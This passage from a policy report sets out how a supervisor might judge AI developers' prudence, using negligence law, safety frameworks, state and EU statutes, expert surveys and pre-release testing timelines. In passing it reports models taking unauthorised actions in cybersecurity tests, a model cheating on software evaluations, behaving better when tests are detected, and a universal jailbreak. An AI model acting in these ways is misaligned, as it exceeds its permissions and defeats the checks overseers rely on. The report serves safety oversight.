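The best-known American case on whether a company need only be as careful as its competitors concerns a tugboat, the *T.J. Hooper*. In March 1928 the *Hooper* and another tug left Virginia towing barges of coal, and two of the barges sank in a gale off New Jersey. Other tugs on the route heard radio warnings of the weather and took shelter, but these two had no working receivers. Very few tug companies supplied receivers at the time.

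In 1932 Judge Learned Hand, writing for a federal appeals court in New York, held the tugs' owner liable anyway. Hand accepted that prudent conduct is usually the same as common conduct, but he wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that a court must then decide for itself what prudence requires. A radio receiver was cheap and reasonably reliable, and any sailor understood the danger of heading into a storm.

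The bank agencies reserve a similar power when they say that a practice can be imprudent even if every bank follows it. Hand also wrote that, since some tug operators had thought a receiver necessary, "we may say that they were right, and the others too slack". Supervisors should be more careful with this remark because, taken alone, it would turn any precaution adopted by one developer into a duty for the rest, which the bank agencies refused to do. The remark makes more sense if the low price of a radio was part of Hand's reasoning.

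Hand made the role of cost explicit in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. On his formula, a person is careless to skip a precaution if B < PL, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of an accident without it, and L the size of the loss. In the invented coding agent example, ordinary controls cut the yearly chance of a $50 billion attack from 2% to 0.1%, so they are worth 1.9% of $50 billion, or $950 million a year. If they cost $20 million, the developer cannot excuse itself by showing that no rival uses them. The examiner should probably leave the developer alone if they cost $900 million, because nobody knows the probabilities well enough to rely on such a narrow margin.

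An examiner also has to find out what the custom is. In 2025 METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the published safety policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The policies had much in common, including measures against the theft of model weights and capability levels that would trigger stronger safeguards. But the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, found much less agreement in practice. Of the seven companies graded in its *AI Safety Index* of July 2025, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive testing for capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Meta and xAI did not, though both had published policies of the kind METR compared.

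Both comparisons are more than a year old and depend on what the companies chose to disclose. A supervisor with access to every developer could determine much more accurately what the companies actually do. Even then, in a field of three to six companies, a single change of policy could turn a common practice into a minority one.

Common industry practice is also better evidence against a developer than for it. Companies may all neglect a danger only because of commercial pressure, but if they all keep up an expensive precaution despite that pressure, they presumably think it necessary. A developer that drops such a precaution should have to explain why, while one that follows common practice has a reasonable but incomplete defence.

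### What developers have promised

A safety framework sets out which capabilities a developer would treat as dangerous, how it will test for them and what safeguards it will then apply. Anthropic published an early example in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised to set thresholds above which they would consider a model's risks intolerable unless they could reduce them, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

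A company can hardly complain that it lacked notice when an examiner holds it to its own commitments. But each Seoul signatory could choose its own thresholds, so two companies could keep the same promise while accepting very different risks. Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause allowing it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to announce any such change publicly. There is a case for the clause, because a developer that alone maintains an expensive precaution may lose customers to a less careful rival without making anyone safer. But the clause may also weaken the promise when competition makes it most useful.

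New York has made these promises enforceable. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within thirty days. An examiner would therefore have a dated record of what the company considered prudent and why it made each material change.

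Holding developers to their promises could lead them to promise less. Suppose one developer promises two outside reviews of each model and obtains only one, while a rival promises none and obtains none. Only the first developer has broken the law, though it was the more careful of the two. A supervisor can avoid making this worse by treating the broken promise as evidence about prudence, not as proof of imprudence. The promise shows that the developer thought a second review was feasible and worth having, so the developer should have to explain why it changed course. A good reason recorded at the time, such as a better test that made the second review unnecessary, should satisfy the prudence limb even if the legal breach remains. One company's promise is very weak evidence against the rival, but similar promises from most of the industry are better evidence of what developers accept.

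The latest joint promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed on 29 September 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Under the accord, companies should have internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, and an internal team to check that the controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator should then assess the controls, and an independent committee of the board should receive reports from everyone involved.

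The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies and the administration set some on 3 December, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for putting technical controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies promised only to "aim" for the board committee to meet by that date. As Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

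From January 2027, an examiner could cite the accord against a signatory that still had no external auditor, since the company and five of its peers had agreed to hire one. The accord would be much less useful against a company whose auditor did a poor job, because the signatories did not agree on what a good audit involves. They did agree to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, so a more detailed standard may follow. For now, the accord creates no regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

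The administration also has a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier systems, which supports an executive order of 2 June. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent by a group of advocates in September, asks Trump to publish the framework so that the process is transparent. A supervisor has another reason to want it published, since an examiner could not fairly cite it against a company that had never seen it.

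### Statutes and the European code

Three laws bear directly on the largest developers. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An Illinois law, SB 315, also starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

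| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The most advanced models, presumptively those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations |
| Developers with the fullest duties | Annual revenue over $500 million | Annual revenue over $500 million | Any provider of such a model, with no revenue threshold |
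| Central safety duty | Publish a framework for catastrophic risk and follow it | The same | Assess and mitigate systemic risks |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if higher |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the two state laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports and share a definition of catastrophic risk, which this report adopted above for the harm limb. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, singles out New York's much shorter deadline for reporting incidents as a marked departure from California's law.

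In both states, a large developer must describe in its framework how it sets danger thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of internal use, among other things, and must review the framework at least once a year. A developer without such a process could not seriously claim to be prudent, even if it was too small for the law to cover. New York's legislators said that the major developers had already made publishing frameworks "an industry best practice". They wrote the law, which requires large developers to publish them, partly because some developers disclosed too little.

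But the states mostly require a description, and a company can accurately describe a weak method and still comply. Neither law specifies how long testing should last. New York's legislators declared in a statement of intent that safety depends partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, but they did not list carelessness among the violations. A developer that found a more efficient way to train an equally capable model could also fall below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and outside the law. Compliance with either statute is therefore a minimum. US courts generally treat safety statutes the same way in accident cases, where a defendant who obeyed the law can still have been negligent.

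The European rules are more substantive. The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods and to reduce the systemic risks they find. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Thirteen independent experts drafted it with input from more than a thousand interested parties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

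The safety chapter defines "best practice" as the methods that providers of these models accept as the best available for assessing and reducing systemic risk at a given time. "State of the art" is a higher standard that covers the forefront of research, governance and technology. Signatories commit to meeting it for some of the most important tasks, including evaluating models.

Suppose every leading developer tests its model's hacking ability on a fixed set of practice targets, and university researchers then publish a method that uncovers considerably more of that ability. The old method remains best practice until developers accept the new one, but a signatory that has promised state-of-the-art evaluations must seriously consider the new method immediately. A bank examiner could not require either method on grounds of prudence, since banks do not have to follow even best practice.

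An AI supervisor who applied the whole code would therefore demand too much. A signatory can fall short of the state of the art, and have to answer to regulators in Brussels for it, without having been imprudent. The more useful parts for the prudence limb are the code's basic steps, such as identifying the serious risks, testing for each and deciding in advance how much risk is acceptable. Methods that are advanced one year may become ordinary the next, so the examiner has to check what developers accepted at the time of the decision.

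The European code has no legal authority over what American developers do at home, and they could object to it on that ground. But the European Commission reports that most of the relevant providers have signed the code and are implementing it, often for the same models they sell in the United States, so it is hard to argue that the basic steps are impractical. Meta has a stronger objection because it never accepted the code. It should be free to show that it manages the same risks equally well by other means, which is also roughly its position under the AI Act.

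### What experts agree on

Surveys seem the most direct way to learn what is generally accepted. In spring 2023, Jonas Schuett, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 92 leading experts at AI companies, in universities and in civil society, and 51 replied. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023) reports that, on average, the respondents agreed with all 50 statements about what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence should do. About 98% agreed that companies should assess risks before deployment, evaluate dangerous capabilities, commission third-party audits of models, restrict unsafe uses, and have people attack their models to find weaknesses.

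These figures show remarkable agreement for a quarrelsome field, but the respondents were few and hand-picked. There were only 51, so 98% is about 50 people. The statements were also general and rarely made anyone weigh a precaution against its drawbacks. The answers usually address the subject of each of the five disputed practices but not the specific point in dispute.

| Practice | What respondents supported in 2023 | What remained open |
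|---|---|---|
| Shortened testing | Risk assessment and dangerous-capability tests before deployment | How much testing is enough |
| No system card | Publishing the results of risk assessments, with exceptions for sensitive material | What to publish, and by when |
| Open-weight release | No open release of powerful models unless the developer can show it is sufficiently safe | What would show that |
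| Internal use without outside review | Treating internal deployment much like external deployment | Whether outsiders need to be involved |
| Deliberate elicitation | Evaluating dangerous capabilities | How hard testers should push |

For example, a supporter and a critic of open release could both agree with the statement on open weights and still disagree about every actual model, because they measure the risk of each model from different baselines. Agreement was strongest on the need to test for dangerous capabilities, which is relevant to both shortened testing and elicitation. But this does not show that 98% of experts would condemn a particular five-day test.

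In a later survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Risto Uuk and colleagues asked 76 experts, including specialists in critical infrastructure and in chemical, biological and nuclear risks, about the effectiveness of 27 possible measures. Three did best: reporting incidents and sharing security information, third-party audits before deployment, and risk assessments before deployment. In each of the four areas of risk covered, more than 60% of respondents agreed that these measures were effective. That is solid support, but well below the 98% in the earlier survey. The samples and questions differ, so the gap proves little, though experts may agree more readily that a company should do something than that it will work.

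Both surveys are now evidence only of past opinion. The 2023 respondents answered a few weeks after GPT-4 was released, and few of them could have had much experience of AI agents that work for hours without supervision. A new survey would be more useful to a supervisor if it described concrete cases, including the model's abilities and the consequences of delay, and asked which conduct was unacceptable. It could use the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then answer again. If the experts still disagreed after several rounds, that would be good evidence that no accepted standard existed, and the examiner could stop looking for one.

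### Standards for outside evaluators

Technical standards are narrower than statutes but can be much more precise. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, is relevant to several of the disputed practices. The Forum is a group of organisations that test AI models independently, and its standard sets minimum conditions for the evaluator's independence, its access to the model and the openness of the process in third-party evaluations.

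Suppose a developer announces that outsiders have reviewed its new model, but the examiner discovers that the evaluator saw only a version with all its safeguards switched on and that the developer could veto the report. The examiner could cite AEF-1 as an external reference for saying that this was not an adequate independent review. AEF-1 could also help in judging whether the auditors that companies hire under the White House accord are useful.

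AEF-1 is little help in deciding whether the developer needed an outside review in the first place. Accountants have detailed standards for conducting an audit, but company law and stock exchange rules determine which companies must have one. Evaluators also have an interest in stricter access conditions, which make their work easier and more valuable. The conditions may still be sound, but an examiner should want to know whether developers and public authorities accept them too.

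General management standards are too broad. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers how organisations of every kind manage their AI systems. A developer could be certified under it and still have no good method of testing whether a model can help to build a weapon.

Both state laws give technical standards a way to gain authority. A large developer must describe how it incorporates national and international standards and "industry consensus best practices" into its framework. If several developers wrote AEF-1 into their frameworks, each would be bound to follow it, and the standard would also begin to count as custom.

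### Who can rule today

The European Commission has held the strongest powers since August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models and impose fines. It can also require providers to reduce a risk, or ask them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Much like a bank supervisor, the Commission prefers to start with discussions, which it calls technical compliance dialogues. Its AI Office discusses a provider's methods and asks for improvements, and the Commission keeps its formal powers for when these talks are not enough.

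The Commission's first formal step was to send out information requests in August. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, and covered safety, security and how the companies train their models. The requests followed several hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. A request is not a finding of wrongdoing, but the answers could give the Commission a picture of industry custom that no outside researcher has had.

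The Commission would also be answering a different question from the one in this report. It has to decide whether a provider met its duties under the AI Act, and a provider could breach one of those duties without being generally imprudent. If the Commission published its reasons, they would still be useful to other supervisors.

New York is the more interesting case because its legislature gave the job to a financial supervisor, the Department of Financial Services, which already examines banks and insurers. The department's new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) will receive incident reports and confidential summaries of the risks of internal use. In September, Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that the hire was Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had run compliance at an AI security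 company. Large developers will pay for the office through a compulsory levy, which partly meets Rosenbacke and colleagues' demand for funding that a supervised company cannot withdraw.

The office has little power to punish developers. It can charge $1,000 a day for a missing or false registration and recover unpaid levies, but only the state's attorney general can go to court for the penalties of $1 million and $3 million. Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI unit for this work on 17 November, a week after the office opened its registration portal, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The RAISE Act gives neither the office nor the attorney general anything like an unsafe-practice finding, so they can pursue a developer for breaking its own framework but not for having a careless one.

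Rules could narrow this gap. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) that the department may adopt any rules it needs to implement the act, while the agency that oversees California's law lacks such broad power. The firm expects that the department may seek a leading role, as it did in cybersecurity. Since 2017 the department has required financial companies to maintain cybersecurity programmes and report serious incidents within 72 hours, the same deadline AI developers now face. EconoTimes' account of the preparations in November covers registration and incident reporting, but no proposed rules on conduct.

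The statute specifically mentions further reporting and publication requirements, so the office would have a strong legal basis for asking developers for more information. A rule that set a minimum standard of testing would be easier to challenge, because the act is about transparency. The whole act may also face a federal challenge. An executive order of December 2025 created a task force to contest state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, and Davis Wright Tremaine regards the New York and California laws as prime targets. If a court struck down the RAISE Act, New York's officials would lose their authority under it, but the frameworks that companies had already published would still be evidence of what those companies thought prudent.

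### An order of weight

When the sources disagree, an examiner should give them weight in this order.

1. *Statutes and official codes.* A breach of a statutory safety duty can support a finding directly. For companies that a statute does not reach, its basic duties are strong evidence of prudence, and so are the basic steps of the European code. The code's state-of-the-art requirements are not.
2. *Developers' promises.* These count heavily against the company that made them. They count against others only when most of the industry made the same promise.
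3. *Industry custom.* A departure from a precaution that nearly every developer takes calls for an explanation. Doing what everyone else does is a defence, but the examiner can overcome it.
4. *Technical standards.* These are good evidence of how to carry out an evaluation, and weaker evidence that a company needed one. They gain weight as developers and authorities adopt them.
5. *Expert surveys.* These can confirm that a general practice has support, but can't settle how much of it a particular developer owed.

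Statutes come first here because legislators hear from people who would suffer the harm as well as from the companies, and they publish the law before anyone has to comply. Legislators understand AI less well than developers do, but the state laws leave most technical choices to the developers, which limits the damage.

The harder choice is between promises and custom. The prudence limb depends on the standards people accept, even if they do not always keep them. This favours promises, although what a company does may reveal more about its real beliefs than what it publishes. A developer usually writes its framework before it knows which release will be late or which rival will get ahead, so the framework is likely to reflect a calmer judgement than a decision made in launch week. If custom outranked promises, companies could also cancel their commitments by all breaking them at once.

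Technical standards rank below custom because a standard that nobody has adopted is only a proposal, however well informed it is. Surveys rank last, mainly because respondents do not bear the consequences of their answers and because the existing surveys are so general. A good survey might still settle the question for an examiner who was unsure whether a precaution was peculiar to one company or supported by most informed people.

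If a developer skips an outside review that it promised in its framework, that most of its rivals obtain and that the European code recommends, the examiner can easily satisfy the prudence limb and concentrate on harm. If the only support for the review is a survey from 2023, the examiner should offer no more than an observation. A developer might comply with every statute, keep every promise and match its rivals, yet ignore an obvious danger that it could remove cheaply. Hand's reasoning would still allow a finding if the examiner could show that the remedy was available at the time and cost far less than the harm it would probably have prevented.

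## Shortened testing before release

OpenAI tested GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in March 2023. On 11 April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that the company had recently given its staff and outside testers just days to evaluate new models (summarised in Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Some testers had less than a week, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, and one said this was a time for more caution.

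The newspaper also found a gap in OpenAI's testing. The company had promised to check whether its models could be misused to develop biological weapons, partly by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on a narrow set of data. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that no standard required tests such as fine-tuning, and that it followed best practice and documented its methods openly.

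### How long outside testers have had

Most published figures on testing time are for outside evaluators. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects figures that developers and evaluators had published. Miclchen used an AI model for the research and spot-checked the results. The last row of the table comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards.

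| Model and release date | Outside evaluator | Time before release |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 7 days at most |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
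| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | One week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

Critics' most specific example is Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic gave the UK institute an early version on 22 September 2025 and released the model on 29 September. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes the access as less than a week in one passage and one week in another. Anthropic described the arrangement as "fairly short notice".

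Outside access was already down to six days in 2024, before the *Financial Times* report, and has gone up and down since, so the table doesn't show a steady decline. The comparison with GPT-4 is also loose, because the six months covered all of OpenAI's testing, while each row covers one evaluator. These figures don't include the time the developer's own staff spent on the model, which a supervisor would need to know and could ask for.

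Google and xAI reported longer periods in a Future of Life Institute survey on models released in 2025. Google said its longest outside evaluation before release lasted three to five weeks, and xAI claimed more than five. But xAI did not name its evaluators, so outsiders cannot ask them how they used the time.

An evaluator may also get no time at all. Citing a *Financial Times* story, Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined to let the UK institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Weeks earlier, the institute had found the previous model, Mythos 5, taking unauthorised actions in cybersecurity tests. A developer has no general duty to use a particular evaluator, and METR did test Mythos 5.1, though for its ability to automate AI research. An examiner should still ask who, if anyone, repeated the cybersecurity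 tests on Mythos 5.1.

### What extra time buys

The most obvious use of extra time is to repeat a test. Suppose an AI agent does something dangerous in a fraction *p* of its runs. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing nothing dangerous in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who sees nothing dangerous in those runs can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of *p* that would make this chance smaller than 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper limit on *p* of about 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 is close to −3.

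If the developer runs 20 copies of the agent in parallel on eight-hour tasks, it completes 60 runs a day. After five days it has 300 runs, and if none fails, the failure rate is probably below 3/300, or 1%. Testing for 28 days gives 1,680 runs, which would lower that limit to about 0.18% if there are still no failures.

That is a real improvement, but the developer could have achieved it in five days by running 112 copies instead of 20, so OpenAI's defence of automation is right about repeated runs. Either period, however, proves little about rare failures. If customers give the agent a million such tasks, a failure rate of 0.18% would mean 1,800 failures. To bring the limit down to one in 100,000, the developer needs 300,000 clean runs, which would take 20 copies more than 13 years. With 20,000 copies it could finish them in five days, so for this purpose computing power matters much more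 than the number of days.

Common failures show up quickly in a good test. The UK institute recorded unauthorised actions in 10 of its 122 runs, or about 8%, most of them by Mythos 5. At that rate, about 35 runs would have a 95% chance of including at least one failure, and a developer with 20 copies could complete them in less than a day. The institute found the problem because it gave the agents internet access and turned off the developer's cybersecurity safeguards, and thousands of runs in a sealed environment might not have revealed it.

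### Where computing power cannot replace time

The 3/*n* limit assumes that the runs are independent, that they resemble real use, and that reviewers notice every failure. If they notice only half of the failures, a clean record over 300 runs supports a limit of 2% instead of 1%. If the model behaves better when it detects a test, the limit may be almost useless for estimating how often it fails in real use.

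Criminals also don't choose their requests at random. In April 2026 the UK institute spent six hours of expert effort on GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. Such a jailbreak might never appear in a random sample of ordinary use, yet work nearly every time once somebody has found it. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that the company's own outside testers had confirmed this. But the institute could not verify the final version of the safeguards. Finding the flaw in six hours supports short, expert testing, but a careful developer also needs to leave time to fix a flaw and test the repair.

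Designing a new test takes longer than running an existing one. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they rely on existing tools and cannot build new ones or rerun tests that went wrong. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before release. It concluded that the experiments it wanted would take significant time to develop, and gave no formal assessment. Anthropic could not have made up for the lack of time by giving Apollo more computing power.

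Testers may also not know what to look for when they start. A person who worked on GPT-4 told the *Financial Times* that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. This is direct evidence that a five-day test of that model would have missed something serious, though it is one person's account of an old model, and today's testers begin with far better tools.

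Reading the results takes time too. In June 2026 METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is roughly the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model cheated so often that the estimate depended on how METR treated the cheating. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* gives a range from 11.3 hours to more than 270, and METR did not consider any of the figures reliable. Somebody has to read such runs to decide what happened. If a person needs half an hour for each of the 1,680 runs in the earlier example, that is 840 hours, or a month's work for five people. AI reviewers can do much of the reading, but people have to check the reviewers as well.

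Some trials have a minimum length. A trial of whether a model helps beginners with laboratory work must last long enough for the beginners to learn and the cells to grow. An agent that might misbehave only in the third week of a project has to be tested for three weeks, even if the developer runs many copies at once.

Evaluators can recover some of the lost time if the developer gives them better access. Charnock and colleagues cite log-probabilities, which show how likely the model is to produce each possible next word. If an evaluator can see that a dangerous answer has a one-in-a-thousand chance, they don't have to ask the question thousands of times. Information from the developer also saves time. METR based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, and used its ten days of access for a few additional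 tests. That seems a sensible use of a short period, though it meant METR relied heavily on what Anthropic supplied.

### Tests on an earlier version

Developers often begin testing before they finish training. They give testers a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training, and keep working on the model. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, the UK institute had an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and SecureBio assessed two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5.

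A former technical employee of OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it was bad practice to test one version and release another. OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Both could be right, depending on how the company changed the model between testing and release. A few days of adjusting its tone probably won't make it better at designing a biological virus, but two more weeks of training on programming problems may well make it better at hacking.

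Developers have shown that they can give testers the final version. METR had the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, xAI told the Future of Life Institute that it released the same version of Grok 4 that had gone through the last round of safety tests, and Anthropic writes that the results in its Mythos 5.1 card come from final versions unless stated otherwise. But a rule that counted only tests of the final version would force the developer either to leave a finished model idle while testing began from scratch or to start testing late. Charnock and colleagues note that longer testing widens the gap between the tested and released versions, because a model can change a good deal over four weeks.

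A developer can do the slow work on checkpoints and then repeat some of the tests on the version it intends to release. One day with 20 copies gives 60 runs, and if none fail, that puts an upper limit of about 5% on the failure rate. This won't rule out rare failures, but it should reveal a large change. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes mandatory waiting periods in which the developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, when the clock starts. An examiner could then confirm which version the testers had without relying on anyone's memory.

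### The case for releasing quickly

A developer can defend a short final test on several grounds besides automation. Many releases are small updates to a model the company has already tested thoroughly. Testing each update for a month would be wasteful and could leave users waiting for fixes to known faults.

The developer may also have been testing throughout training, in which case the last five days only confirm what its staff have known for months. In September 2026 OpenAI said it would let outside groups assess models during training as well as before launch. Testing during training would be a better answer to the 2025 criticism than a few extra days at the end, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, reported that OpenAI had named no partner and set no terms of access. An examiner should give credit only for completed tests, with dates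 and results.

Staged release is the most persuasive defence when a model is much more capable than its predecessor. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview generally because its capabilities had increased so much, and offered it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. In June Anthropic released the next model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and blocked work in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 went to a few trusted partners without the relevant blocks. A developer that releases a model in stages can learn from real use while few people could use it to cause harm, and can withdraw it if something goes wrong.

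But the public version is only as safe as its blocks, so the developer still has to test them before the general release. The developer also has to gather evidence during limited use. Anthropic acknowledged in the Mythos 5.1 card that its evidence on the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) was somewhat weaker than for Mythos 5, because staff had used the newer model less. Anthropic did not think this changed its conclusions much. Still, it suggests that developers learn things from weeks of ordinary use that they would not learn from prepared tests alone.

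Finally, the number of days is easy to manipulate. A developer can grant access seven days before launch but leave the evaluator only two working days of useful testing. A fixed minimum would also apply to harmless updates. Its advantage is that testers would no longer have to prove a danger exists to get time to look for one. annawang suggests starting at ten calendar days and perhaps rising to 90, with a capability threshold to exempt harmless models. No legislature has adopted the idea, so an examiner could not fault a developer for ignoring it.

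### What the European code expects

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* comes closest to an official standard on testing time. Its signatories commit to giving evaluation teams time to "competently design and/or adapt, debug, execute, and analyse" their tests, as appropriate for the risk, the method and how new the method is. The chapter gives 20 business days or more as an example of a suitable period for most of the risks and testing methods it covers.

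The code requires appropriate time for evaluations and gives 20 business days as an illustration, so Charnock and colleagues overstate it when they write that it "requires" 20 business days for most evaluations. A signatory can justify less time for a familiar test of a modest risk, and may need more for a new test of a grave one. According to miclchen, AEF-1, the standard for outside evaluators, describes at least 20 business days as "often necessary" for substantially novel systems. Twenty business days are four weeks, the longer of the two periods in the calculation above. METR had half that time with Mythos 5.1, and the UK institute had less than a sixth of it with Opus 4.6.

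Under the code, signatories carry out lighter tests at chosen points during training and a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market. They need not repeat earlier work that is still appropriate. Qualified outside evaluators must take part in the full assessment, with two exceptions. One is for a developer that searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. That developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

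The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one the developer has already assessed. The new model must not create a materially different route to harm. Its scores on quick, up-to-date benchmarks must be no higher than the old model's, apart from a negligible margin or minor gains that add no material risk. The developer also must not know of any other difference that would materially increase the risk. These conditions are a good working definition of a minor update, and an examiner could use them for companies that never signed the code.

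Charnock and colleagues try to make the code more precise by proposing three levels of access.

| Level | What evaluators can do | What they are told | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Question the model, read its reasoning and switch off its filters | Basic facts about training, tests and safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Also fine-tune the model and see its log-probabilities | Also how the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 business days | Significant capability jumps |
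| AL3 | Also inspect and alter the model's internal workings | Also full internal reports and details of the training data | More than 20 business days | Step changes, or releases that depend on the results |

The levels would help a developer and an evaluator agree on terms, and they rightly tie access to how much the model has changed. They are less suitable as a minimum. The lowest level gives evaluators four weeks even for a minor update, for which the code might require no outside evaluation. Charnock and colleagues also link AL1 to the code's "best practice" and AL2 to its "state of the art", but the prudence limb of the supervisory test requires neither. Charnock and colleagues accept that the code is open to interpretation and that their picture of current practice depends on public information. For example, they found no company that had given evaluators more than 20 business days,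 but xAI had told the Future of Life Institute that it had done so.

The US government chose a similar period for its own tests. The executive order of June 2026 created a 30-day window in which developers can show their most capable hacking models to national security agencies before release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed the testing framework in August. Because participation is voluntary and the agencies cannot block a launch, the window is weak evidence of a duty to wait, but it does suggest that a month is a workable period for testing a dangerous capability.

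### Ruling on a minor update

The three cases that follow are invented, and the rulings are not findings about any company named above.

A developer corrects some faults in a model that it fully assessed four months ago. It spends five days running its existing tests on the final version. The scores match the old ones within the margin of error, and the model has no new tools. No outside evaluator takes part.

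The supervisor should make no finding. The developer has checked for an unexpected change, which is the most likely problem, and even the European code would probably not require outside testing. If the developer kept poor records of the comparison, the examiner might offer an observation.

The ruling would change if the developer gave the updated model a new power, such as access to customers' computer systems, because the old tests did not cover it. It might also change if the developer made many small updates and compared each only with the one before. Ten updates that each raise a score by 2% raise it by about 22%. The examiner should therefore insist on a comparison with the last fully assessed model.

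### Ruling on a large capability jump

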